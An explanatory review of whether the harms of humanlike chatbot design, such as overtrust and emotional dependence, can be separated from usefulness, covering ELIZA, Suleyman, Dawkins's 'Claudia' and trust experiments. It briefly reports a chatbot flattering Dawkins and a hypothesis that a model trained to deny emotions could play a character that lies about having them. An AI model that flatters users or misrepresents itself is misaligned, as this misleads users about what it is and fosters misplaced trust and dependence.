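# Humanlike Design in AI Interfaces: Whether Its Harms Can Be Separated from It, and the Alternatives

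## What makes an AI interface humanlike, and what would it mean to separate that from harm?

Humanlike design in artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a system features that people associate with a person. Most AI products for the general public have many such features. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reply to typed or spoken messages in fluent sentences, call themselves "I", apologise for mistakes, express pleasure or concern, and keep much the same personality from day to day. They run on large language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of text plausibly. These models can explain a tax rule, find a bug in a program or summarise a contract, and none of these tasks obviously requires an apology or a personality.

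Critics argue that much of the harm around chatbots, such as misplaced trust and emotional dependence, comes from their humanlike presentation rather than their capabilities. If they are right, a company could remove the humanlike features and much of the harm while keeping the chatbot useful. This claim, which we call separability, is hard to test because the humanlike features have several sources, some of them unplanned, and because people readily see a person in a machine that has hardly any such features.

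### Anthropomorphism and humanlike design

Writers use "anthropomorphism" both for something users do and for something companies do. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review of 57 robotics studies that found seven definitions of the word, though the studies most commonly gave none. They use "anthropomorphism" for a person perceiving human qualities in a machine, and "anthropomimesis", from the Greek for imitation, for a maker building humanlike features, or humanlike cues, into it. A plainer name for the second is "humanlike design". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make the same distinction for chatbots. Their examples of features a maker can add include names, voices, faces, emotional language and first-person self-reference.

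Humanlike design and anthropomorphism can each occur without the other. People anthropomorphise machines that have almost no humanlike features, and Axelsson and Shevlin expect that a machine with too many humanlike cues may seem fake to users, and so less like a person. They hold the designer responsible for impressions that result from aggressive design, but assign more responsibility to the user when the impression comes from an unusual interpretation of an ordinary machine. They make an exception for children and people with cognitive impairments, whose vulnerability designers should foresee even when the cues are few.

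Measurement tends to blur the distinction between an interface's humanlike features and how humanlike people find it. One database of robots records physical features that anyone can count, such as eyelashes and noses, and uses them to predict how humanlike people will find each robot. Chatbots lack these physical features. Their cues are mostly phrasing and timing, and researchers have to decide which phrases count as humanlike.

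### Where the cues come from

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their landlord has kept their deposit and asks what to do. Dots pulse for a second or two, then a reply appears word by word. It begins, "I'm sorry to hear this. I know how stressful these things are." It then lists steps for getting the money back and ends, "I'd be happy to help with the letter." The steps come from the model's ability, but nearly everything else is a cue that makes the interface seem human.

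Some of an assistant's humanlike behaviour, such as expressing sympathy, comes from the text the model learned from. In pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict how documents continue, and many of those documents contain people talking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that good prediction requires the model to simulate those people, much as a novelist has to work out what a character would say next. The model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and the assistant that users meet is one of them. The paper gives examples of humanlike cues that nobody seems to have asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and it appeared to play worse when it did. The three researchers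 work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they know of nothing in Claude's later training that directly rewards displays of emotion. They are well placed to know, but they are also the theory's proponents, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. *AI Automatons* (2025) makes the more general point that until recently only humans used language, so a system that learned it from human writing can seem humanlike without anyone intending it.

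In post-training, which comes next, developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to deliberately adjust the model towards the replies they prefer. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically. It also describes humanlike behaviour as the default and says the company would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it. So the condolences over the deposit come from both a habit of human writing and a company's decision to encourage it.

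A product's maker then adds a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes an experimental chatbot called Day, whose system prompt told it to keep a consistent character, refer back to earlier conversations, write casually like a friend, show curiosity about the participant's life and present itself as human. Day also behaved in humanlike ways that the prompt had not asked for. It took turns smoothly, gave emotional responses that fitted the context and closely mirrored the participant's language.

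All of this reaches the user as wording. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection of conversations, along with replies to 100 prompts they designed to draw out humanlike language. They identified 17 humanlike behaviours. Some are obvious, such as apologies ("I apologize for the confusion") and enthusiasm ("Glad you enjoyed it!"), while others are easy to miss, such as "I made several changes", which implies someone who decides things. By their own account they read the replies generously, and they count the phrase "I see" as a hint of a body. The models they prompted, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are also well out of date. Their list is therefore useful for naming humanlike cues but is a poor guide to how often today's chatbots use them. They also observed that disclaimers about being an AI appeared in the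 same conversations as the humanlike expressions and did not displace them, which should remain relevant to newer models.

A product's voice and appearance can make it seem humanlike. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) describe visual cues ranging from two dots for eyes to an avatar with the face of a known individual, and they warn that users feel uncomfortable when a system looks more capable than it is.

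A chat window can make an AI interface humanlike even without a face or voice. Cheng and Murthy (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, point out that chatbots adopted the layout of messaging apps, where the other party is a friend. The two sides take turns, text streams in as if someone were speaking, and blinking dots make computation look like reflection. In January 2026, ChatGPT's opening screen read "Where should we begin?", while Claude's notice that it was an AI and could make mistakes appeared in the smallest type on the page. Their paper is a design argument and does not measure the effect of the window by itself.

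### What a designer can change cheaply

The outer layers of a humanlike interface are easy to change. Anyone who runs a chatbot can rewrite its system prompt in minutes, swap its voice, delete its avatar or replace the pulsing dots with a progress bar. Experimenters rely on this. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) added one humanlike feature to a GPT-4 chatbot with a single sentence that called for emoticons and "emotive text art". *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) created four versions of a chatbot by changing only the system prompt. The versions differed in surface features such as reply length and emoji, and in social features such as warmth.

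Training is harder to control. A company that builds on someone else's model usually has no access to pre-training, and even the model's developer can shape its character only imprecisely. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes that work as "more of an art than a science". Marks and colleagues also suspect that an assistant trained to deny having emotions might learn to play a character who has them and lies about it. This is a prediction from their theory, and they report no experiment on it.

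Xiao and colleagues think researchers have focused too much on risk, and argue that designers can "dial up or down" humanlikeness to suit a system's competence and purpose. Karami and colleagues doubt that designers have this much control, since a model trained on human communication may keep producing humanlike language whatever the policy. Both could be right about different features. Telling a model not to use emoji probably works. It is just as easy to write an instruction to remove every trace of a human speaker, but that instruction conflicts with everything the model learned in training.

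### ELIZA and the social response to computers

People responded to machines this way long before any of these layers existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, now generally recognised as the first chatbot. The program searched each sentence for a keyword, used a template to cut the sentence into parts, and combined some of the parts with a stock phrase (Weizenbaum, 1966). Given "It seems that you hate me", it found "you" and "me", dropped "It seems that", swapped the pronouns and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated any other verb in place of "hate" the same way. When it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on".

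Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know nothing without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist is ignorant about boats. In this sense, the insight people found in ELIZA was their own, "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Even so, some of them were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum admitted that one of the program's main aims so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and he saw a danger in how easily it kept up the illusion.

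Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* reports that Weizenbaum later recalled his secretary trying ELIZA for the first time and asking him to leave the room so she could continue in private. He grew more alarmed, writing in 1976 that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", and he spent much of the rest of his life warning about using computers in roles that call for human judgment. The tendency to read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify is now called the ELIZA effect. The original evidence for it is anecdotal, because Weizenbaum did not count how many users were taken in or for how long. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue, as Freire and colleagues report, that the impression wears off quickly with ELIZA but not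 with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a longer-lasting impression need not be more accurate, and that better performance may simply make the effect stronger.

Firmer evidence came in the 1990s, when Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues found that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another. In one experiment, people who had just used a computer tutor rated it more favorably when they entered the rating on that same computer than when they used a different one, as if to be polite. The participants knew what a computer was. People can therefore respond socially to a computer without holding a false belief about it, so correcting such a belief may not stop the response.

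### Agency and experience

A survey of 2,040 people, which So and colleagues summarise, found that people see minds as having two main dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to plan, communicate, exercise self-control and act morally. Experience is the capacity to be conscious and to feel things such as pain, pleasure and hunger. A person can credit a system with one and not the other, and Freire and colleagues stress that people can think an AI is competent without thinking it feels anything.

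The reply about the deposit contains both kinds of cue. The offer to help with the letter suggests that the chatbot can take on tasks, and the condolences suggest that it can feel sorry. These cues plausibly lead to different problems. A user may follow bad advice because the chatbot seems to have thought about it, or grow attached to the chatbot because it seems to care. A designer who removed all the sympathy might reduce attachment a good deal without making users any less likely to follow bad advice.

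### Three questions

Separability is really three claims, each of which needs its own test.

One question is whether changing the humanlike cues changes the harm when the model and task stay the same. Comparing users of a companion app with users of a coding tool cannot settle this, because the two groups want different things and the products may run on different models. A proper test would randomly assign people to systems that differ only in those cues. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* shows how to do this by using fixed scripts to control the main content of a chatbot's apology, explanation and promises while varying its humanlike features. But the experiment looked at how helpfully people behaved towards it, not at whether the chatbot harmed them.

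Another question is whether the system stays as useful when its humanlike cues are removed. Xiao and colleagues count sophisticated reasoning, such as solving mathematical problems, among these cues, and Karami and colleagues include reasoning and judgement in their list of 17 humanlike behaviours. On that definition, a capable AI is humanlike by definition, and removing the cues would make it less capable. Separability is therefore worth testing only if "cue" refers to the manner of a response, so that a reply about a lost deposit could drop the condolences but keep the steps for recovering the money. Even then, some cues are hard to separate from usefulness. "I'm not sure" is a humanlike phrase that also carries information, and for a user who came for comfort, the sympathy may be the useful part. Karami and colleagues therefore describe an "empathy paradox", in which the behaviours that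 some users value most may also carry the greatest ethical risks.

The last claim is that people stop treating the system as a person once the cues are gone. ELIZA gives reason to doubt this, and so does an older experiment that Freire and colleagues describe, in which people who watched triangles and circles move around a screen saw pursuit, conflict and fear.

Answering yes to one of these three questions doesn't settle the others. Warm language might cause dependence, but the only thorough way of removing it might make the model worse at its work. The answer would then be yes on cause and no on ability. A chatbot might stop saying "I" and apologizing, answer every question as well as before, and still have users who confide in it because its replies are fluent. Or users might come to see the system as a machine and keep following its wrong answers because they trust machines. There is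 already evidence that perception and outcome don't always change together. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* found that humanlike design raised anthropomorphism, but that the design's effects on engagement and trust differed around the world. An experiment that measures only how human a chatbot seems therefore doesn't measure harm. Full separability requires a yes to all three questions for the same cues and the same harm.

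## Why do critics blame humanlike presentation and not the AI's abilities?

Critics of humanlike design mostly accept that chatbots are useful and object to the imitation of a person. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

1. Companies choose the humanlike cues and could choose otherwise.
2. The cues lead users to infer that the system understands them and cares about them.
3. The understanding and care are absent, or at least nobody has shown that they exist.
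4. Because of what they infer, users trust the system, confide in it, grow attached to it and obey it as they would a person, and some of them come to harm.
5. The system could give the same answers without the cues.
6. So companies could avoid the harm and keep the usefulness.

Most of the critics' argument rests on empirical questions: how far companies choose the humanlike cues, how the cues affect users, and whether a model answers as well without them. It is harder to settle whether models lack the understanding and care that the cues suggest, because that depends partly on what counts as understanding and partly on the science of consciousness. Blaming the presentation also assumes that nothing else would cause the same harm once the cues were gone.

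By 1993, long before modern chatbots, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman was objecting that presenting a computer as a person misleads people about what it can do and weakens their sense of control. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that a program can perform empathy but not feel it, and that people who get used to the performance may start to expect less of one another.

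### How far companies choose the cues

In *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2023) argues that there is "nothing necessary or inevitable" about chatbots presenting emotions, personalities and opinions that they lack. Chatbots pick up these qualities from human writing, but Claypool says they pick up abuse and prejudice from it too. Companies pay contractors to reduce the abuse and prejudice, with imperfect results, because a toxic chatbot would put customers off. They could also spend money on reducing the humanlike qualities. Claypool argues that many do the opposite because people like and trust a chatbot that seems human, which makes it a good way to sell them things.

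In *All Too Human?* (2024), Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted a name, a voice and a typing icon as deliberate choices, but much of the humanlike language as a by-product of training. They are milder critics than Claypool, since they also think the effects of humanlike AI are often benign.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, makes the strongest claim that humanlike presentation is a choice. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Suleyman (2025) described "seemingly conscious AI", a system that shows the outward signs of consciousness so convincingly that people believe it is conscious. He predicted that such a system would not emerge by accident, but only if somebody engineered it. In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, Suleyman (2026) repeated that the illusion is no accident, but he also explained that models write "I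 decided" because people write that way. Both statements can be true only if leaving a cue in place counts as choosing it. That is a weaker kind of choice than adding a voice or an avatar, but it is enough for the argument as long as the company can remove the cue.

Suleyman's own products show the commercial pressure toward humanlike design. Fortune (2025) reported that his team has worked on giving Microsoft's Copilot assistant humour, empathy and a voice with more humanlike pauses and inflections. The article also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agrees with Suleyman that conscious-seeming AI "is a design choice".

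### Search engines, and where manner meets ability

Search engines show that people will use and value an information service with almost no humanlike cues. For decades people have typed questions into a box and got useful results from a page with no "I", no sympathy and no personality. The tenant whose landlord kept the deposit could have found the same rules, deadlines and template letter this way.

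Search engines are a less helpful precedent for whether a chatbot could work like that. They mostly pointed to pages that other people had written, so they hardly needed a manner of their own, and they could not adapt the letter or answer a follow-up question. People also typed their symptoms and worries into the plain search page, so some disclosure evidently needs no humanlike cue.

Some abilities are also humanlike cues, which makes the two hard to separate. Suleyman listed eight ingredients of seemingly conscious AI: fluent language, an empathetic personality, memory, claims of subjective experience, a sense of self, apparent motivation, planning and autonomy. Customers pay for several of these, and Suleyman conceded that an AI that remembers and can do things is far more useful than one that doesn't. He still wants an AI that "maximizes utility while minimizing markers of consciousness",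 but those two aims conflict for memory and autonomy. Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics specialist at IBM, made a similar point in an article that IBM published. She said that natural language, memory and empathy can each be included because it is useful, and that the impression of a conscious being comes from the combination.

Suleyman's proposals are easier to reconcile with usefulness. He wants an AI never to claim that it feels shame or jealousy, that it suffers, or that it wants to go on living, and he wants it to interrupt the conversation occasionally to remind users what it is. None of this would obviously make the AI less capable. These changes would also leave in place the memory and fluent conversation that, by his account, do much to create the illusion.

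Akbulut and colleagues expect harms such as emotional overreliance to become more likely as AI systems become more capable. If they are right, presentation and ability can cause harm together. An expression of concern might be harmless from a clumsy chatbot but persuasive from one that remembers last month's conversation and gives good advice.

### Twenty-one concerns

The fullest catalogue of what could go wrong is the taxonomy by Freire and colleagues, who sort twenty-one concerns into five overlapping groups.

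| Group | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | People trust the system's knowledge more than its performance justifies | Accepting answers unchecked; scientists mistaking better predictions for better understanding |
| Affective | People form misplaced attachments or sympathies | Emotional dependence; manipulation by a trusted "friend"; unsafe replies about self-harm |
| Human agency | People lose some control over their decisions or some of their skills | Flattery that sways a decision; loss of practice in reasoning |
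| Normative | People misjudge who is responsible and what deserves moral concern | Blaming "the AI" for a company's failure; unfounded claims for machine rights |
| Societal and institutional | Organisations and the public act on false impressions | Political and commercial manipulation; weaker human oversight |

The list's compilers warn that it does not rank the concerns by frequency, severity or strength of evidence. Some of the concerns hardly depend on humanlike presentation. Freire and colleagues compare the loss of skills to the effects of satellite navigation. In one real-world experiment, drivers who followed audiovisual guidance were worse at orienting themselves and recognising the route than drivers who used paper maps. People can lose a skill by relying on a device that they don't regard as a companion, and Freire and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established that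 humanlike design makes people delegate more of their thinking over time.

### Three routes from cue to harm

Critics attribute overreliance to replies that sound like a knowledgeable person, which lead users to credit the system with knowledge and stop checking its answers. Freire and colleagues describe a preregistered study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming that partly fits this account. Participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The study was correlational, but it suggests that critics worried about bad advice should look at confident phrasing before apologies and condolences. People may also think a system is competent because it often is, which complicates blaming its humanlike presentation.

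In three experiments with 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave found that people who could consult an AI did worse on reasoning problems than people who had no AI when its advice was faulty. Consulting the AI also raised their confidence, even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave did not vary any humanlike cues, so their experiments show the harm of overreliance but do not connect it to humanlike presentation.

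Humanlike systems can draw out private facts by building rapport. The user feels that someone is listening and says things that people usually tell only a friend, but in practice the information goes to the company that runs the system. Akbulut and colleagues say that trust and attachment lead users to compromise their own privacy. They also cite work on healthcare robots suggesting the opposite effect, in which a humanlike robot can make patients feel ashamed and therefore reluctant to share information that matters to their care. A humanlike cue may therefore increase or reduce disclosure, depending on whether the user would rather tell a friend or a machine.

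Emotional dependence begins with signs of care. A user who takes them as real may come to feel that the relationship is mutual. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for the companion app Replika. Some users believed the chatbot had needs they were obliged to meet, and occasionally put those needs before their own. Because the posters chose to write about their experience, the posts show that this kind of dependence exists, but not how common it is or what caused it.

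A finding about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa comes closer to separating the effects of manner from those of ability. According to Akbulut and colleagues, users who felt familiarity and affinity with their assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one. A difference in ability can't explain that reluctance. It could come from affection for the assistant's personality, but it could also come from habit.

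### Richard Dawkins and "Claudia"

Some users conclude that an AI is conscious. Google dismissed the engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 after he said publicly that its chatbot was sentient. Claypool notes that in the same year, Replika's maker heard almost every day from users who believed their chatbot was sentient. In spring 2026, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins described the experience in unusual detail in two UnHerd essays.

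In *When Dawkins met Claude*, Dawkins (2026) started from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in written conversation. He reasoned that the longer and more searching the interrogation a machine passes, the more confident we should be that it is conscious. Turing had imagined asking for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. Claude wrote one in a couple of seconds, then wrote others in Scots, in Gaelic and in the styles of Kipling and Keats. Dawkins asked what more it would take to show that a machine is conscious.

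That part of the case rests on ability, but other parts look more like a response to manner. Dawkins named his Claude "Claudia" and showed it text from a novel he was writing. Hunter (2026), in *Is AI already conscious?*, reports that Dawkins found the reply so sensitive that he typed, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" When he asked about its perception of time, it called his question "possibly the most precisely formulated" that anyone had ever asked about its existence, and Dawkins wondered whether a being capable of such a thought could be unconscious. He kept his remaining doubts to himself "for fear of hurting her feelings". Gizmodo quotes him as writing, "I totally forget that they are machines."

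Dawkins was not a naive user, but he still found it "extremely hard" not to treat Claudia and a second Claude, "Claudius", as genuine friends, and he introduced them to each other by letter. In the second essay, Dawkins (2026) mentioned that he knew chatbots flatter people. He had tested two fresh instances of Claude by asking one whether Donald Trump was the best American president and the other whether he was the worst. Both gave much the same noncommittal answer. He also noticed that Claude kept wishing him good night in the morning.

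Claude also did not tell him that it was conscious. When he asked what it was like to be Claude, it said it did not know whether it had an inner life, then called the conversation "genuinely engaging". The letters between Claudia and Claudius express the same uncertainty and end with sisterly and fraternal affection. Karami and colleagues saw a similar mixture in ChatGPT's replies.

Many academics were hostile to Dawkins's belief that his chatbot was conscious. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused him of confusing intelligence with consciousness, and Seth (2026), in *Richard Dawkins’ chatbot isn’t conscious*, called the chatbot "just all talk". By November Dawkins was less sure. Hoskin reports in *Dawkins’s leap of faith* that when asked whether he still believed it, Dawkins replied "I don't know" and admitted that he had perhaps been foolish to stick his neck out. He still wanted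 to know how anyone who expects a future machine to be conscious would recognise one.

The episode shows that a well-informed person can befriend a chatbot and come to believe it is conscious. It is weaker evidence that the cues were responsible, since nobody can say what Dawkins would have concluded from a system that wrote the same sonnets but never used "I". The essays don't record any harm to him. Suleyman fears a political harm, in which enough people believe that their AI is suffering, or loves them, to demand rights for it, and society splits over the demand. Freire and colleagues add a private harm, the guilt of users who think they have let a chatbot down.

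Such a belief is mistaken if the AI has no inner life, but may not be if the inner life is merely unproven. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, insists that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In its constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, Anthropic calls the question deeply uncertain. Suleyman objects that this amounts to teaching Claude that it may be conscious, and he sees Claude's "I don't know" as another humanlike cue that a company chose. Anthropic presumably considers that answer honest and thinks a flat denial would claim more than anyone knows. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that Suleyman would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence of consciousness.

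The critics' argument can hold despite this disagreement, because it requires only that the presentation create a stronger impression of an inner life than the evidence supports. A chatbot that professes affection does this whether its chance of having an inner life is nil or small. Freire and colleagues discuss the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's rule that AI systems should evoke emotional responses in users that suit the systems' actual capacities and moral standing. They point out that designers can't follow the rule precisely while that moral standing is in doubt, and they recommend avoiding interfaces that encourage people to infer sentience from humanlike behaviour.

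### Who makes a chatbot seem like someone?

Anthropic was one of several contributors to Claudia. Dawkins supplied the name, the sex and the role of friend, and he coached Claude to seem more human. When it answered a playful question with a paragraph of encyclopaedia facts, he told it that a human would never do that and called it "a dead give-away". Turing's game had given him a reason to treat good conversation as a sign of a mind. UnHerd also contributed by publishing the letters.

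In *Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance*, Maeda and Stark (2025) argue that developers, designers, users, culture and institutions together "animate" a chatbot, making it seem like a social agent. They examined cases in which companion apps were linked to severe harm, including suicide, and concluded that current remedies overlook how many sources contribute to this effect. Freire and colleagues summarise four impressions that Maeda and Stark think result from it: that the chatbot knows the user, that it is sure of what it says, that it feels concern, and that the company is watching over the conversation. The last impression best supports Maeda and Stark's argument, because a user could believe the company is watching over the conversation without reading any humanlike phrases.

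Research on users partly supports the objection. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made more aware of their loneliness saw the same vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human. But their review also gives the critics some support. Studies more recent than those of Nass and his colleagues suggest that people adjust how socially they behave to the cues a technology offers. If so, removing cues should make the response less social, even among users already inclined to respond socially.

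Maeda and Stark's paper is conceptual and does not measure how much each party contributes. It undermines the simplest version of the argument, that the cues cause the harm by themselves and removing them would end it. A more modest version still holds, because the cues can be worth removing without being the only cause, and a company can control its system prompt, product name and advertising but not a customer's loneliness or how films have portrayed robots. Maeda and Stark do not excuse companies. They want all the parties to share responsibility, and they count the unequal power between them as an obstacle.

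Their objection makes the benefit of a plainer design harder to predict, and the benefit probably varies between users. People who want company may imagine the whole personality that the designer left out, as Dawkins imagined much of Claudia's, while people checking a tax rule have little reason to. The critics most want to protect the people who want company.

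## Does a more humanlike chatbot win more trust and reliance?

Experiments give limited support to critics' expectation that humanlike cues make people trust a chatbot too much and follow its bad advice. In experiments that change the cues but keep the same model, the cues usually make the chatbot seem more humanlike, but they have seldom made people trust it more. Fewer experiments have tested whether people follow its advice, and their results conflict. In the one that should worry designers most, people were more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answers when it gave them warmly.

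Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking the advice. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, or that the user should have checked. A person can distrust a chatbot and still follow it because they have nothing better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed research on how people use AI advice and found clear gaps in what researchers measure. The critics' argument depends on overreliance, because more trust would do no harm if it were warranted.

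### A trust game played for money

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, by Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments. In a preliminary study that did not vary the chatbot's design, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own languages with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious to some degree. But when asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People wrote about the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Many of those who rated it as conscious may not have thought about consciousness until they read the question. The percentages for the written answers are rough,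 because an AI model sorted the answers and the two people who checked its work often disagreed with each other.

The researchers used these answers to design an experiment with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They divided the humanlike cues into two groups, one for the chatbot's appearance and delivery and the other for its sociability. For appearance and delivery, the humanlike version had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machinelike version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a steady, neutral style. For sociability, one version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the other kept to the facts and the task. This two-by-two design produced four chatbots, each with about 600 users. Because all four also ran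 on GPT-4o, the researchers could measure the effects of each group of cues alone and together.

The cues made the chatbot seem more humanlike. On a five-point scale, people rated the chatbot with both kinds of cue 0.386 points higher than one with neither. Appearance and delivery cues alone added 0.204 points and sociability cues alone added 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. Ratings of the chatbot's competence, intelligence and consciousness did not change significantly.

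Participants then played a trust game, which economists use to measure trust through choices instead of ratings. Each player received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to give back. A player who sent 50 points kept 50, and the chatbot received 150. If it returned 75, the player finished with 125, but if it returned nothing, the player finished with 50. A player gains by sending points only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives, so the number sent indicates how much the player trusts it.

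People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least. The difference was a Cohen's d of 0.002, and by convention 0.2 is small. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

A small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect, so a non-significant result alone does not show that an effect is absent. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a better method, in which researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether the data rule out an effect that large in either direction. In a medical example from *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients with lower back pain say they feel slightly better once their pain falls by about 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, so a trial could test whether a treatment's effect is smaller than that. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues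 set their threshold at a d of 0.20, and the data ruled out differences that large. A separate Bayesian analysis found that the data were between 12 and 35 times as likely if the cues had no effect on trust as if they had one. This is good evidence that the cues made no noticeable difference to how people played.

The study is weaker evidence about overreliance. The researchers told players that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, so the game measured whether people expected generosity from a selfish partner. Someone asking about a tax rule has to judge whether the answer is correct, which is a different kind of trust. The researchers also asked people to rate their trust in the chatbot and in the correctness of its information. Humanlike design did not significantly raise these ratings across the whole sample, but ratings can't show whether people would have accepted a wrong answer.

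Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people did not think the humanlike chatbot was any more competent. Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, argue that people fear betrayal more from an AI that seems to make its own decisions. This could also explain the result, because humanlike cues might make a chatbot both more appealing and more threatening, with little overall effect on trust. The trust game cannot show which explanation is right.

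### More conversation, and differences between countries

The cues did increase how much people talked to the chatbot, with users of the most humanlike version sending more messages than users of the least humanlike one (d = 0.25). The more humanlike chatbot also wrote longer replies without being told to, and these may have encouraged people to write more. A company that profits from attention could therefore have reason to make its chatbot humanlike even if users don't trust it more. Customers may want this too, since 76% of people in the ten-country study said they would prefer a chatbot more humanlike than the one they had just used. The chats lasted only a few minutes, so they can't show whether extra conversation leads to attachment.

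People in different countries may react in opposite ways that don't show up in the overall averages. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend, and it raised their trust ratings. In Japan, the version with a humanlike appearance and delivery but little sociability lowered all three. The researchers suggest that Japanese users, being more familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems fake.

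These differences between countries are much less certain than the overall result. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.40 or larger. The researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five would reach significance by chance even if the cues did nothing. In Japan, the chatbot with both kinds of cue did not seem significantly more humanlike than the one with neither, so it is unclear whether people there were reacting to humanlikeness at all. The researchers call these results exploratory, but they rely on them in recommending that rules for humanlike AI vary with culture.

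The experiment was also limited to four- or five-minute text conversations about everyday topics. People may respond differently to a voice, after months of use, or when they are ill and want advice. The model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, is now old. It was also sociable by default, so even the chatbot designed to seem machinelike conversed fluently. The results therefore can't show how people would treat a system with hardly any humanlike cues.

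Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells chatbots, and Schimmelpfennig did the work while there. They say Google had no role in designing the study or deciding to publish it, and they have put the data online. They wrote an analysis plan in advance, but an upload problem kept them from formally registering it before they collected data. None of this makes the trust-game result less convincing, but their conclusion that risk is "not inherent to humanlike design" goes further than the experiment, which measured trust and engagement over a few minutes and did not measure harm.

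### Does seeming humanlike make a chatbot seem trustworthy?

People who find a chatbot more humanlike often trust it more. This correlation is one reason many researchers expect humanlike design to increase trust, but it does not show that the design causes the trust.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested eight versions of a financial-advice chatbot on 1,256 people. The versions differed in picture (a man's photograph or a computer), name (David or a bot number) and style (friendly with small talk, or distant and procedural). The friendly style had the largest effect on how humanlike the chatbot seemed, adding 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20, a borderline result, and the name made almost no difference.

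None of these cues, alone or combined, significantly changed participants' trust in the chatbot's competence or their sense that it was warm and meant well. But participants who found the chatbot more humanlike, whichever version they had used, trusted it more on both measures. Those who trusted its competence more also saw less risk in following its recommendation. Reani and colleagues conclude that humanlikeness lowers perceived risk by increasing trust, especially among people who know little about finance.

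That conclusion goes beyond the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned people to a design, but they could not randomly assign how humanlike each person found it. Someone who likes chatbots may rate one as both humanlike and trustworthy without either opinion causing the other.

Even if every link in this chain were causal, the overall effect would be small. The most humanlike design scored 0.57 points higher on perceived humanlikeness than the most machinelike one. Among people who knew little about finance, each additional point was associated with 0.093 points less perceived risk, by way of trust in competence. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of about a twentieth of a point on a seven-point scale. An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect that small, so its null result for trust is less conclusive than the one from the trust game. In the raw data, people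 who found the chatbot more humanlike saw slightly more risk in its advice, with a correlation of 0.10.

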